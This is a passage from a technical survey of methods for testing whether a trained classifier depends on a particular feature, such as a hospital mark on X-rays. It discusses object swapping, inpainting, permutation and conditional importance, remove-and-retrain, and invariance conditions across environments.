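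Plumb and colleagues searched about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. In one pair, the classifier relied on people to detect toothbrushes, even though the two were almost uncorrelated. People appear in 54% of photographs with a toothbrush and in the same share of all photographs. Conversely, in smaller training sets with a controlled correlation, even a very strong positive correlation caused little or no loss of accuracy on balanced data for 5 of 13 pairs. Correlations in the training data therefore don't reliably show which features a model relies on, so the model itself still needs testing.

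SPIRE also found cases where one object counts as evidence against another, such as a cat against a tie. Few photographs contain both, so removing the cat provides few test cases. Pasting cats into photographs of ties provides more, but the cats may end up in odd places.

After finding that a classifier depends on a feature, Plumb and colleagues retrain it on edited photographs to weaken that dependence. They warn that a classifier can easily do well on one type of edit if its training included the same type. So for classifiers retrained with grey boxes, they report results on photographs edited by inpainting. A tester who doesn't know how a model was trained can guard against this problem by using several types of fill.

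### What an inpainter leaves behind or invents

An inpainter changes only the pixels inside the region it receives. If that region follows the outline of a tennis player, the player's shadow stays on the court. The outline may also be incomplete. Plumb and colleagues had no outlines for photographs of skin lesions with coloured stickers, so they located the stickers by grouping parts of the image by colour. This method had a recall of 86.7%, so it missed about 13% of what it was meant to find. A model that still responds to the remaining pieces would appear to ignore the stickers.

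An inpainter can also add things that were not in the original image. It paints whatever usually appears in such surroundings, so it may paint a hand next to a tennis racket left in mid-air. On a medical image, the new pixels might resemble healthy or diseased tissue, and a good diagnostic model should respond to either. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that complex replacement methods can introduce artefacts.

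A better inpainter does not necessarily solve the problem. A perfect one would draw the missing region from its true distribution given the rest of the image. In the running example, the missing region is the corner of an X-ray that contained the hospital's mark. The second trace P still shows which hospital took the image, so the perfect inpainter would produce a realistic image with the mark painted back in.

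Testers check swaps by running a separate classifier on the edited images. That check is harder here, because P remains in the image and the classifier can identify the hospital from P. The tester needs to confirm that the mark itself is gone, by eye or with a detector that receives only the corner where the mark was.

### Shuffling a column of a table

For tables, the most common test is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. The tester first measures the model's loss, such as its squared error, on a set of labelled rows. They then shuffle the values of one column among the rows, leave the other columns in place and measure the loss again. The importance of feature $j$ is the average increase:

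$$I_j=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[L\big(y_i,f(\tilde x_{ij},x_{i,-j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde x_{ij}$ is the value that row $i$ receives in the shuffle, and $x_{i,-j}$ is the row's values in the other columns. Because the shuffle is random, testers usually repeat it several times and average the results.

Shuffling avoids having to choose a fill value, since every new value comes from the same column. But it breaks the column's links with the other columns as well as its link with the label. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a table with columns for pregnancy and gender, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men.

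Conditional importance avoids this by drawing $\tilde x_{ij}$ from the distribution of feature $j$ among rows with the same values in all the other columns, so a man would always get "not pregnant". In an intermediate version, relative importance, the tester chooses which of the other columns to condition on. *xplainfi* (2026) presents an R package that includes all three versions and several ways of estimating the conditional distributions.

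### The extrapolation argument

Hooker and Mentch explain why shuffling can give misleading results. In one of their simulations, the outcome $y$ is $x_1$ plus a little noise. A second feature, $x_2$, has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. They trained a random forest on 200 of these points, which all lie close to the diagonal where $x_1=x_2$.

Shuffling $x_2$ spreads the points over the whole square. Some now have a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, a combination with no training data nearby. Each tree predicts the value of such a point from the training points in the same leaf, the final group into which the tree sorts similar inputs. In some trees, those training points have high values of both features, and in others they have low values of both. If half of the trees predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the forest predicts 0.5, although the correct value is about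 0.9. The forest therefore responds to $x_2$ in the corners of the square, which makes $x_2$ appear important when it is shuffled.

A larger simulation had ten features and 2,000 rows. Five of the features had the same effect on the outcome, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair as more important than the other three, and often as more important than a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. In ordinary linear models, shuffling ranked the features correctly, because these models extrapolate in a straight line outside the data, which matched the true relationship in this simulation.

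Hooker and Mentch want to know which features matter for the outcome. For that purpose, the forest's response to $x_2$ is an error, since $x_2$ has no effect. But if the question is whether the forest ignores $x_2$, the response shows that it does not. If the correlation weakens in future data, the forest's predictions will depend on $x_2$.

### Proposals to restrict the shuffle

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) show how extreme the effect can be in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to the Boston Housing data, which records home prices in 506 districts. Shuffling the zoning column raised the loss by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84.3, so the model then did much worse than guessing the average price for every home.

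Their main proposal is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict:

1. Convert each column to ranks, and convert the ranks to the matching values of a normal distribution.
2. Predict the converted feature from the other converted columns, and record the error for each row.
3. Shuffle these errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

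With this method, the loss for zoning rose by 0.72 instead of 220. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the converted columns jointly follow a normal distribution. This condition is hard to satisfy for a column that contains only 0 and 1, such as one that records whether a hospital's mark is present.

They also tried knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve the correlations between them. With knockoffs, the loss for zoning rose by 54. The two restricted methods therefore differ by a factor of 75 on the same model and data, so a tester should not rely on just one. The effect also depends on the type of model, since restricting the shuffle made much less difference for a random forest trained on the same data.

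A restricted shuffle can also hide a dependence. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct values for the simulation with ten features, using the true function instead of a trained model. When the two correlated features are made independent, each has an importance of 0.167. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional importance of each falls to 0.033, although the function still depends on them in the same way. As the correlation approaches 1, a restricted shuffle can change the feature less, so it has less effect on any model's predictions.

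*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) raises the same objection and notes a practical problem with a simple way to restrict the shuffle, exchanging values only between rows that are similar in their other columns. When there are many columns, few rows are alike, so the groups have to be broad and the shuffle still creates unrealistic rows.

The unrestricted shuffle therefore has an advantage for testing whether a model ignores a feature. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the average squared change in output under an unrestricted shuffle is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. Under a restricted shuffle, this average can be zero even for a model that depends on the feature everywhere. The loss, however, is harder to interpret under an unrestricted shuffle. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that its statistical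 guarantees then need the extra assumption that the shuffled rows could also occur in real data.

### Change in output and change in loss

A model that ignores a feature should give the same predictions after the feature is shuffled. Permutation importance measures only whether predictions get worse, and they can change without getting worse. Suppose that a clinic uses model B, which outputs S for patients with a pacemaker, and that half of these patients have the mark regardless of whether they have pneumonia. Model B is then correct for half of them, both before and after a shuffle. Its accuracy stays the same on average, although the shuffle changes half of its outputs for these patients.

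Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, set out what each version of the loss-based test can show. Nonzero conditional importance means that the feature carries information about the label that the other features lack. A tester who only wants to know about the model doesn't need this fact about the data. Zero importance does not show that the feature is unrelated to the label, since the model may have failed to learn the relation.

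Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the two measures, the rise in loss and the average squared change in output, are equal if the model predicts every label perfectly and the loss is squared error. In that case, any change in output is an error. Real models make mistakes, and some changes in output correct them, so the two measures can differ.

Comparing outputs also needs no labels, so a tester can shuffle the column in a million unlabelled records and count the rows in which the output changes. The loss is more useful for judging how much the dependence matters. If a lender's model changes 5% of its decisions when the sex column is shuffled, the change in loss shows whether those decisions get worse on average, but the model fails the requirement in either case.

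### Results for the five test models

The table shows how often each model's score changes. The figures for erasing S are percentages of marked images, and the others are percentages of all images. In the last column, each image receives both S and P from the same randomly chosen image.

| Model | Erase S | Shuffle S | Resample S given the other inputs | Shuffle S and P together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
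| A: R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: R, but S when C is present | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C: R + P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| D: R + S − P | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| E: R + max(S, P) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

Erasing the mark does not reveal the dependence in models C and E because P remains in the image. Shuffling also adds marks to unmarked images, which reveals the dependence in E. Half the images are unmarked and half of those receive a mark, so E's score changes in a quarter of all images. Model D's score changes whenever the shuffle changes S, which happens in half the images.

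As with swapping, model C's dependence on the hospital appears only when the tester shuffles both traces together. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling correlated features jointly for a similar reason, but they also retrain the model afterwards. The joint shuffle again misses model D.

Resampling S given the other inputs changes no model's output, because P always equals S and so the resampled value always matches the original. All five models pass only because the test never altered an input, so the passes are not evidence that any of them ignores S. A tester can detect this problem by measuring how often the resampled value differs from the original. If P differed from S in 1% of images, resampling S from P would change the mark in about 2% of them, and model D's score would change in each of those.

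Relative importance is a compromise. If the tester resamples S given R and C but not P, the mark keeps its link with the medical evidence but loses its link with the second trace. Model D's score then changes in 38% of images and model E's in 19%.

Models like D can arise in ordinary training. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with products of pairs of features on 7,000 rows of data. Two of the features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, were almost identical and unrelated to the outcome. The trained model contained the term $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$, which nearly cancels on real data. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the cancellation, and this term alone then adds about 0.26 to the squared error, which was originally 0.01. For this reason, they advise against inferring from a high permutation importance that a feature is linked to the outcome. The high importance still correctly indicates that the model responds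 to $x_1$.

If any shuffle of a table column changes a deterministic model's output, the model is not functionally independent of that feature. The change is a false alarm only if the tester cares solely about realistic inputs, as with model D. A pass is good evidence if the tester compared outputs, the shuffle changed the feature in many rows, and those rows included the contexts that matter. A shuffle can still miss a dependence that appears only in rare contexts. A 95% chance of catching model B takes about 6,000 images, twice as many as when the tester swaps the mark directly, because a shuffle leaves half of the marks unchanged.

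If covering a hospital's mark on an image with a black box changes the model's output, the model may be responding to the box rather than to the missing mark. The result is probably a false alarm if covering an equally large region elsewhere changes the output just as often, or if the effect disappears with a different fill. An unchanged output is weak evidence that the model ignores the mark if the fill leaves traces of it, or if the image contains another trace of the hospital that the model could use instead.

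## Deleting the feature from the data and retraining

The tester deletes the feature from both the training data and the test data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much less accurate it is than the original. If the feature is a hospital's mark covered by a black box, the box is less likely to distort the test because the new model has learned from images with such boxes. Any loss of accuracy then comes from missing information, not from strange inputs. The drawback is that the test measures the new model instead of the original.

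### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how much retraining matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of altered ones. The same kind of network trained from scratch on altered photographs classified 63.53% of altered test photographs correctly. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the useful information, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar inputs.

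Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), has a narrower purpose than testing whether a model ignores a feature. It ranks attribution methods:

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. Use an attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
3. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour. Make separate datasets with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
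4. Train new models from random starting weights on each altered training set, and measure their accuracy on the matching test set. Hooker and colleagues trained five per dataset, because accuracy varies between runs.
5. Compare the results with those from deleting the same share of pixels at random.

If an attribution method finds the pixels that matter, deleting them and retraining should reduce accuracy faster than deleting random pixels. Gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random deletion. Two methods that combine the gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image did far better. One averages the squares of the gradients, and the other takes their variance.

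### Leaving out one named feature

Someone who wants to know about a hospital's mark has already chosen what to delete and doesn't need an attribution method. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed a procedure for this case called leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, where a covariate is an input column. The tester fits one model with all the columns and another without column $j$, then compares their errors on new data. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, define the quantity that this estimates as

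$$\psi_j=\mathbb E\big[L\big(Y,\mu_{-j}(X_{-j})\big)-L\big(Y,\mu(X)\big)\big],$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\mu$ is the best predictor that uses every input, and $\mu_{-j}$ is the best predictor that uses every input except $X_j$. For squared error, they show that it equals

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(X)\mid X_{-j}\big)\big],$$

which is how much the best prediction still varies once the other inputs are known. Conditional importance, which resamples a feature given the others, targets the same quantity. If the other inputs determine $X_j$, both are zero, however well $X_j$ predicts the label.

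The table shows the best results any new model could achieve in the running example. Log loss penalizes a model for giving the correct label a low probability, so lower is better.

| Deleted inputs | Best accuracy | Best log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.36 |
| S (the mark) | 90% | 0.36 |
| S and P (both traces of the hospital) | 80% | 0.72 |
| R (the sign of disease) | 90% | 0.47 |

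Deleting S costs nothing because P carries the same information. Deleting both leaves only R, which matches the label in 80% of images.

The last row shows a weakness of accuracy as a measure. When R and S disagree, the best guess is always to follow S, so deleting the only real sign of disease doesn't lower the best accuracy. It does make the predicted probabilities worse, which raises the log loss. Ewald and colleagues prove that for optimal models, LOCO with log loss is zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other inputs contain. With squared error, a nonzero value still proves that the feature adds information, but the value can be zero even when the feature does add some.

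Random variation makes small losses hard to interpret, and the usual t-test doesn't work here. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) explain in *Semi-knockoffs* that when the feature is irrelevant, the variance of the LOCO statistic vanishes, which breaks the normal approximation the test relies on. Fitting the second model on separate data fixes this but makes the test much less likely to detect a real effect.

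### Why the result does not depend on the audited model

The main objection to using either method to audit a model is a short argument:

1. Once the tester has chosen what to delete, the retrained model's accuracy depends only on the data, the training procedure and chance.
2. The audited model's weights therefore have no effect on that accuracy.
3. Two models trained on the same data can differ in whether they use the feature.
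4. So the retrained model's accuracy cannot show which of the two uses it.

The first premise needs a qualification for ROAR, because the original model influences the attributions and so the choice of pixels to delete. Hooker and colleagues accept that the model they evaluate is not the one that produced the attributions, but they argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. When the tester names the feature in advance, however, the original model has no influence on what is deleted.

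Models A to E illustrate the third premise. Deleting S leaves the best accuracy at 90%, and deleting both S and P lowers it to 80%, whichever model the hospital is auditing. The result is therefore the same for model A, which ignores the mark, and model D, which responds to it in every image.

Comparing the retrained model's accuracy with the audited model's doesn't distinguish models A and D either. Both are 80% accurate, so deleting S and retraining appears to improve each by 10 points. They give the same score on every real image, so no measure of accuracy on real images can tell them apart.

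Researchers in natural language inference, where a model judges how a hypothesis relates to a premise, have disagreed about this. In SNLI, a large dataset for the task, certain words in the hypothesis give away the label. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone and got 70% accuracy, compared with 91% when it could read both sentences. Researchers had often taken such hypothesis-only results as a sign that models trained on both sentences also rely on these words.

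Srikanth and Rudinger tested the full model directly. They picked examples that a simpler model could already classify, most of which were likely to contain giveaway words, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. The hypothesis stayed the same, so a model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and be wrong. On 300 rewritten SNLI examples, the full model was right 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of label change. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it was right only 42% of the time. They conclude that training on hypotheses alone shows only that a model might be ignoring the premise.

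Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, also object that a model trained on part of the input is a different model. They instead ran a swap test on ten datasets, replacing one part of the input with the same part of a random example and counting how often the prediction changed. Some models relied on one part alone, and whether they did depended mainly on the dataset, so the fairly reassuring result for SNLI doesn't apply to every task. GPT-3 also became less sensitive to the swapped part as it received more worked examples, even though its accuracy improved.

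### Redundant features

Hooker and colleagues anticipated the problem that S and P create. If accuracy doesn't fall after a deletion, either the deleted features were uninformative or the same information remains in other features. They therefore keep deleting features in stages and look for a sharp drop in accuracy when the last copy of the information is removed.

One test of this method used artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, all of it the same information. The features were deleted in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. With retraining, a linear model's accuracy stayed flat until 75% of the features were gone and then fell sharply. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which wrongly suggested that the first features deleted were useful.

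The same approach works in the running example as a test of the data. Accuracy stays at 90% after deleting S and falls to 80% after deleting P as well. But the auditor has to delete P too, and someone auditing real X-rays may not know that it exists. There may also be many more than two copies of the same information, since a network can classify photographs well from a tenth of their pixels.

Deleting in stages doesn't help ROAR if a model ignores an informative feature. Model A uses only R, so a correct attribution ranks R first. After R is deleted, a retrained model still reaches 90% by using the mark, even if any one of the other three inputs is deleted too. If a false attribution ranked S and P first, deleting them would lower accuracy to 80%. Lower accuracy counts as better in ROAR, so the false attribution would rank above the correct one.

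Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, handle redundancy by recomputing the attributions after every round of retraining, a method called recursive ROAR. If "great" is masked in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it," the word "liked" still shows that the review is positive. A model retrained on the masked text has to use "liked", so the new attributions should pick out that word to mask next. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, recursive ROAR found the ideal order of deletion, while ordinary ROAR did not. On long, repetitive hospital records, only recursive ROAR showed that gradients were better than random masking at identifying the words that reveal diabetes.

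Recursive ROAR could help a tester find an unknown proxy. If the first model relies on S, the model retrained without S has to rely on P, and its attributions may show this. But from the second round onwards, the attributions describe the retrained models, not the audited one. Madsen and colleagues say that the method evaluates a model architecture and cannot evaluate a specific trained model.

### Information in the pattern of deletion

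Retraining also lets the new model learn from the location of the deleted pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If a good attribution picks out the object and ROAR deletes it, the retrained model can still infer the answer from where the pixels are missing.

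Let $x'$ be the altered image, $M$ the mask that marks the deleted pixels, and $Y$ the label. Rong and colleagues split the information that $x'$ gives about $Y$ into three terms:

$$I(x';Y)=I(x';Y\mid M)+I(M;Y)-I(M;Y\mid x')$$

The first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which ROAR is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third offsets the second if the mask is hard to work out from the altered image. Filling the removed pixels with one fixed colour makes the mask easy to see, so the third term is close to zero and offsets almost none of the second.

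The effect can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the same kind of network on the full images. Madsen and colleagues describe a similar leak in text. If "bad" counts as evidence of a negative review, ROAR masks it in the negative reviews, so any remaining "bad" is a sign of a positive review.

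A tester can easily delete a hospital's mark from the images but leave the same information in them. If a grey box covers the mark wherever it occurs, the box appears in exactly the images that had the mark, and the retrained model can use the box instead. Its accuracy would then stay at 90% even though the mark is gone. To prevent this, the tester should paint over the same corner of every image, whether or not it contains a mark.

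When the deleted region has to differ between images, a less visible fill helps. Rong and colleagues replace each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. With this fill, attribution methods ranked in nearly the same order with and without retraining (the rank correlations were 0.84 and 0.94, depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels were deleted first). They therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD, for remove and debias. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. ROAD works only for images because the fill relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out. Since ROAD runs the original model without retraining, it is a form of repainting and carries the same risk that the fill itself changes the output.

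### A better score from less information

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that an attribution can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coins, and let the label be $X_1$. Suppose that a model is equally likely to rely on either coin, and that the attribution correctly ranks that coin first. ROAR deletes the top-ranked coin and retrains:

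- If the model relied on $X_1$, only $X_2$ remains. It is useless for predicting the label, so accuracy is 50%.
- If the model relied on $X_2$, the coin $X_1$ remains, and accuracy is 100%.

The average is 75%. With a fixed rule that always ranks $X_1$ first, accuracy is 50% in both cases, so the rule scores better on ROAR than the correct attribution, even though the rule is the same for every model.

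Song and colleagues looked for the same effect in real networks by blurring attribution maps before ROAR used them. Blurring a map doesn't involve the model, so it can't add information about the model. They compared the blurred and original maps on three image datasets, with nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion, which gave 81 comparisons for each of two filters. Max-pooling improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons, and a Gaussian blur improved it in 76. Under ROAD the counts were 76 and 78. Some of the differences were small, and the comparisons aren't independent because they share datasets and models, but the direction is very consistent.

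The likely reason is that a blurred map deletes solid patches, while a sharp map deletes scattered pixels that can be inferred from their neighbours. Song and colleagues deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs at random, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% with scattered pixels and 28.2% with a rectangle.

This also applies to named features. If deleting a large object, such as a person, lowers accuracy, part of the loss may come from the size and shape of the hole. As with repainting, a useful control is to delete an equally large region elsewhere, but here the tester has to retrain the model before comparing.

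### Negative attributions and partial retraining

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for why standard attribution methods do poorly on ROAR. ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with negative scores remain. A negative score means that a pixel counts against the predicted class, often because it is stronger evidence for another class. In one of the paper's handwritten sevens, the pixels with negative scores form a 1. If many sevens leave a similar shape, the retrained model can learn to classify that shape as a 7.

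On handwritten digits, Cai and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels in the order given by integrated gradients, and a retrained network still reached 97.0% accuracy. Accuracy was only 78.6% when the pixels were deleted at random. They propose keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the rest, so that higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. By this measure, integrated gradients beat random selection and the other attribution methods in their tests with small networks.

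They take this partly as evidence for their procedure, because integrated gradients has stronger theoretical support. That argument is weak if the purpose is to test whether integrated gradients works well. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, and found that this barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison mixed signed and unsigned attributions.

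Their other proposal, which is more relevant to auditing, is to freeze the original model's hidden layers and retrain only the classification head, the final layer that turns hidden values into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, this takes about a hundredth as long as full retraining. It also keeps most of the audited model intact, which partly answers the objection that retraining tests a different model.

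The new head can still behave differently from the old one. Suppose model A's hidden layer has one unit that records R and another that records S, and its head gives S a weight of zero. A new head trained on the original images would use S and reach 90% accuracy, while one trained on images without the mark would reach only 80%. The tester might conclude that model A uses the mark, when its hidden layer only records it.

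### The cost of retraining

ROAR takes a lot of compute because it requires training new models for every attribution method and every level of deletion. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks.

To test one named feature, five training runs with the feature and five without it are often enough to detect a large difference, although a small one may need more. Even ten runs are infeasible for the largest models, and Madsen and colleagues note that repeated fine-tuning is already hard with large language models. The tester also needs the original data and training procedure, which people outside the company that built the model rarely have.

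Many teams start from a pretrained model and train it further on their own data. Deleting the feature from that data doesn't remove what the model learned about it in pretraining. For example, a language model fine-tuned on résumés without names was still pretrained on billions of words of text that included names, so its output may change if someone later gives it a résumé with a name.

### What retraining does establish

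Retraining without a feature shows how much accuracy on the task, as the data define it, depends on that feature. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% without S and P, a hospital that forbids the use of both should expect to lose about 10 percentage points of accuracy on similar patients. If accuracy doesn't fall, there is little reason to keep the feature in the data, even if the current model uses it.

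Comparing this result with the audited model's accuracy can sometimes prove that the model uses the feature. In the running example, no model that ignores both S and P can be right more than 80% of the time. Suppose the hospital diagnoses pneumonia whenever the score is at least 1. Models C and E are then right in 85% of images, so they must use S or P. Similarly, the gap between 91% and 70% on SNLI is strong evidence that RoBERTa uses the premise in many examples.

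This comparison works only if the retrained model is close to the best possible one. If it is badly trained, an audited model that ignores the feature could beat it and so appear to use the feature. The comparison also misses weak or unhelpful dependence on the feature. Model B beats the 80% limit by only 0.01 points, which is too little to measure in practice, and model D doesn't beat it at all.

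Retraining also gives the tester a reference model that has never seen the feature. If the feature is a separate column and the original model fails the audit, the simplest response may be to deploy the reference model instead, although it can still use proxies such as P.

The reference model can also help find suspicious cases. Trained without S or P, it should diagnose pneumonia whenever R is 1. Models C and E disagree with it in 13% of images, model B in 0.026%, and models A and D in none. Two real networks trained on the same data disagree on some inputs by chance, so the tester should train several reference models and check how often they disagree with one another. If the audited model disagrees with them more often than that, the images on which it disagrees are good candidates for swapping the feature and testing the audited model itself.

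## Comparing data in which the feature's link to the label differs

A tester can run the audited model itself, rather than one retrained without the feature, on unedited real data from several hospitals, periods or groups of patients. Researchers call each of these datasets an environment. If a mark on the images is associated with pneumonia in one environment but not in another, a model that relies on the mark should make different mistakes in the two. The tester needs to know the feature's value for every image, and usually the label too.

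The tester can compare the results by checking whether accuracy is the same in every environment, whether the error rate among patients with the same label is the same with and without the feature, or whether the model's output is statistically independent of the feature. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### Accuracy when the link changes

A tester can make several environments from one large dataset by choosing which images to keep. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares models on the original test set, a balanced subset in which the label and the feature are unrelated, and an inverted subset in which 95% of the images have combinations of label and feature that were rare in training. A model that ignores the feature should do about equally well on all three.

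Suppose the hospital diagnoses pneumonia whenever a model's score is at least 1, and let $q$ be the fraction of images in which the mark matches the label. The diagnoses from models C and E are then correct for a fraction $0.4+0.5q$ of images.

| Model | Original ($q=0.9$) | Balanced ($q=0.5$) | Inverted ($q=0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80.01% | 79.97% | 79.93% |
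| C and E | 85% | 65% | 42.5% |

The second trace P still always equals S because these are real images. The check therefore tests whether a model ignores the hospital, rather than the mark alone, and model D passes it.

The subsets are much smaller than the original dataset. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 images have a mark that disagrees with the label, so the inverted subset can have only about 1,050 images. Accuracy measured on so few images is uncertain by more than 2 percentage points, which is too much to detect model B's drop of less than 0.1 points.

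Veitch and colleagues tested BERT models this way, using models that predicted from the text of a clothing review whether readers had found it helpful. In the training data, the label matched the review's sentiment only 30% of the time. An ordinarily trained model became less accurate as the share of matches in the test data rose, and at 80% it did worse than chance.

Equal accuracy can be misleading if the tester compares whole hospitals. At the hospital that uses the mark, 90% of patients have pneumonia, compared with 10% at the other. A model that outputs only S diagnoses pneumonia in every patient at the first hospital and in none at the second, so it is right 90% of the time at both.

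Accuracy can also differ for harmless reasons. If the true sign R appeared in 90% of pneumonia patients and was absent in 70% of the others, model A would be right 88% of the time at the first hospital and 72% at the second, only because the hospitals have different shares of sick patients. Labels may also be noisier in some places, and Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this can give even an invariant model a different loss in each environment.

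### Errors for each combination of label and feature

Splitting the images by both label and mark avoids these problems with the share of sick patients. The table shows the error rate in each group.

| Model | Pneumonia, mark | Pneumonia, no mark | Healthy, mark | Healthy, no mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 19.98% | 20.08% | 20.08% | 19.98% |
| C and E | 0% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
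| S alone | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Models C and E are wrong about every healthy patient whose image has the mark. Their overall error rate of 15% doesn't reveal this because these patients make up only 5% of the data.

The relevant comparison is between groups with the same label. A high error rate among pneumonia patients may only mean that pneumonia is hard to see, but a higher rate among those without the mark than among those with it needs another explanation.

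Because decisions can hide changes in the score, the tester also has to compare the scores themselves.

### Independence and the direction of cause

Among pneumonia patients, models A and D have a mean score of 0.8 with or without the mark. Models C and E have a mean of 1.8 with the mark and 0.8 without it. If the tester doesn't separate patients by diagnosis, model A has a mean of 0.74 with the mark and 0.26 without it, which could lead the tester to conclude wrongly that model A uses the mark.

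Separating by label is not always right, however. Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues gives the condition that a counterfactually invariant model, one whose output would be the same had the feature been different, must satisfy. Write $Z$ for the feature, $Y$ for the label, and $\perp$ for statistical independence:

- If the label causes the input, then $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$. The output must be independent of the feature among examples with the same label.
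- If the input causes the label, and the label and the feature may share a common cause but did not affect which examples entered the dataset, then $f(X)\perp Z$. The output must be independent of the feature outright.
- If the input causes the label, and the link comes from such selection and not from a common cause, then $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$. This case also requires the link to be purely spurious, meaning that once $Z$ is known, the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect contains everything the input can reveal about the label.

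The X-rays are an example of the first case, because pneumonia causes the shadow on the lung. An invariant model can use only the parts of the image that the hospital does not affect, such as R. These parts are related to the hospital only through the diagnosis, so they are unrelated to it among patients with the same diagnosis.

Helpfulness votes are an example of the second case, because readers vote after reading the review. Suppose all book reviews are positive, all other reviews are negative, and half of each kind are well written. Suppose also that readers find a review helpful if it is well written or about a book. A model that scores only writing quality ignores sentiment. It gives high scores to half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it passes the unconditional test. Among helpful reviews, though, it gives high scores to half of the positive ones and all of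 the negative ones, so the conditional test would wrongly fail it.

Veitch and colleagues used each condition as a training penalty and found that the wrong one worked worse. In one experiment, they hid a signal in the words "the" and "a" in product reviews, then trained BERT to predict the review's score. The score causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. With this penalty, the share of predictions that flipped when they swapped the signal fell to 1.4%. The best result with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%, and low sensitivity came with a large loss of accuracy. In another experiment where the label also caused the text, the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty at all.

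*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds a third condition, calibration. Calibration requires that, among people with the same prediction, the label is equally common in each group, or $Y\perp Z\mid f(X)$. Anthis and Veitch match each condition to a way the data can become biased.

| Source of the link | Example | Condition |
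|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | Race affects which crimes the police report, but not who commits them | Independence outright |
| Selection on the label | Sick people and richer people are more likely to have lab tests | Independence given the label |
| Selection on the inputs | A bank has data only on people whose finances and group led them to it | Calibration |

Model A badly fails calibration. Among images with a score of 1, 97% of those with the mark show pneumonia, compared with 31% of those without it. So a model that ignores the hospital passes one of the three conditions and fails the other two. The tester needs to know how the data arose in order to choose among the conditions.

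### Sample size

Model B passes in any test of ordinary size. Among pneumonia patients, its mean scores with and without the mark differ by only 0.001. To detect such a gap with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{0.001^2}\approx 2.5\text{ million}$$

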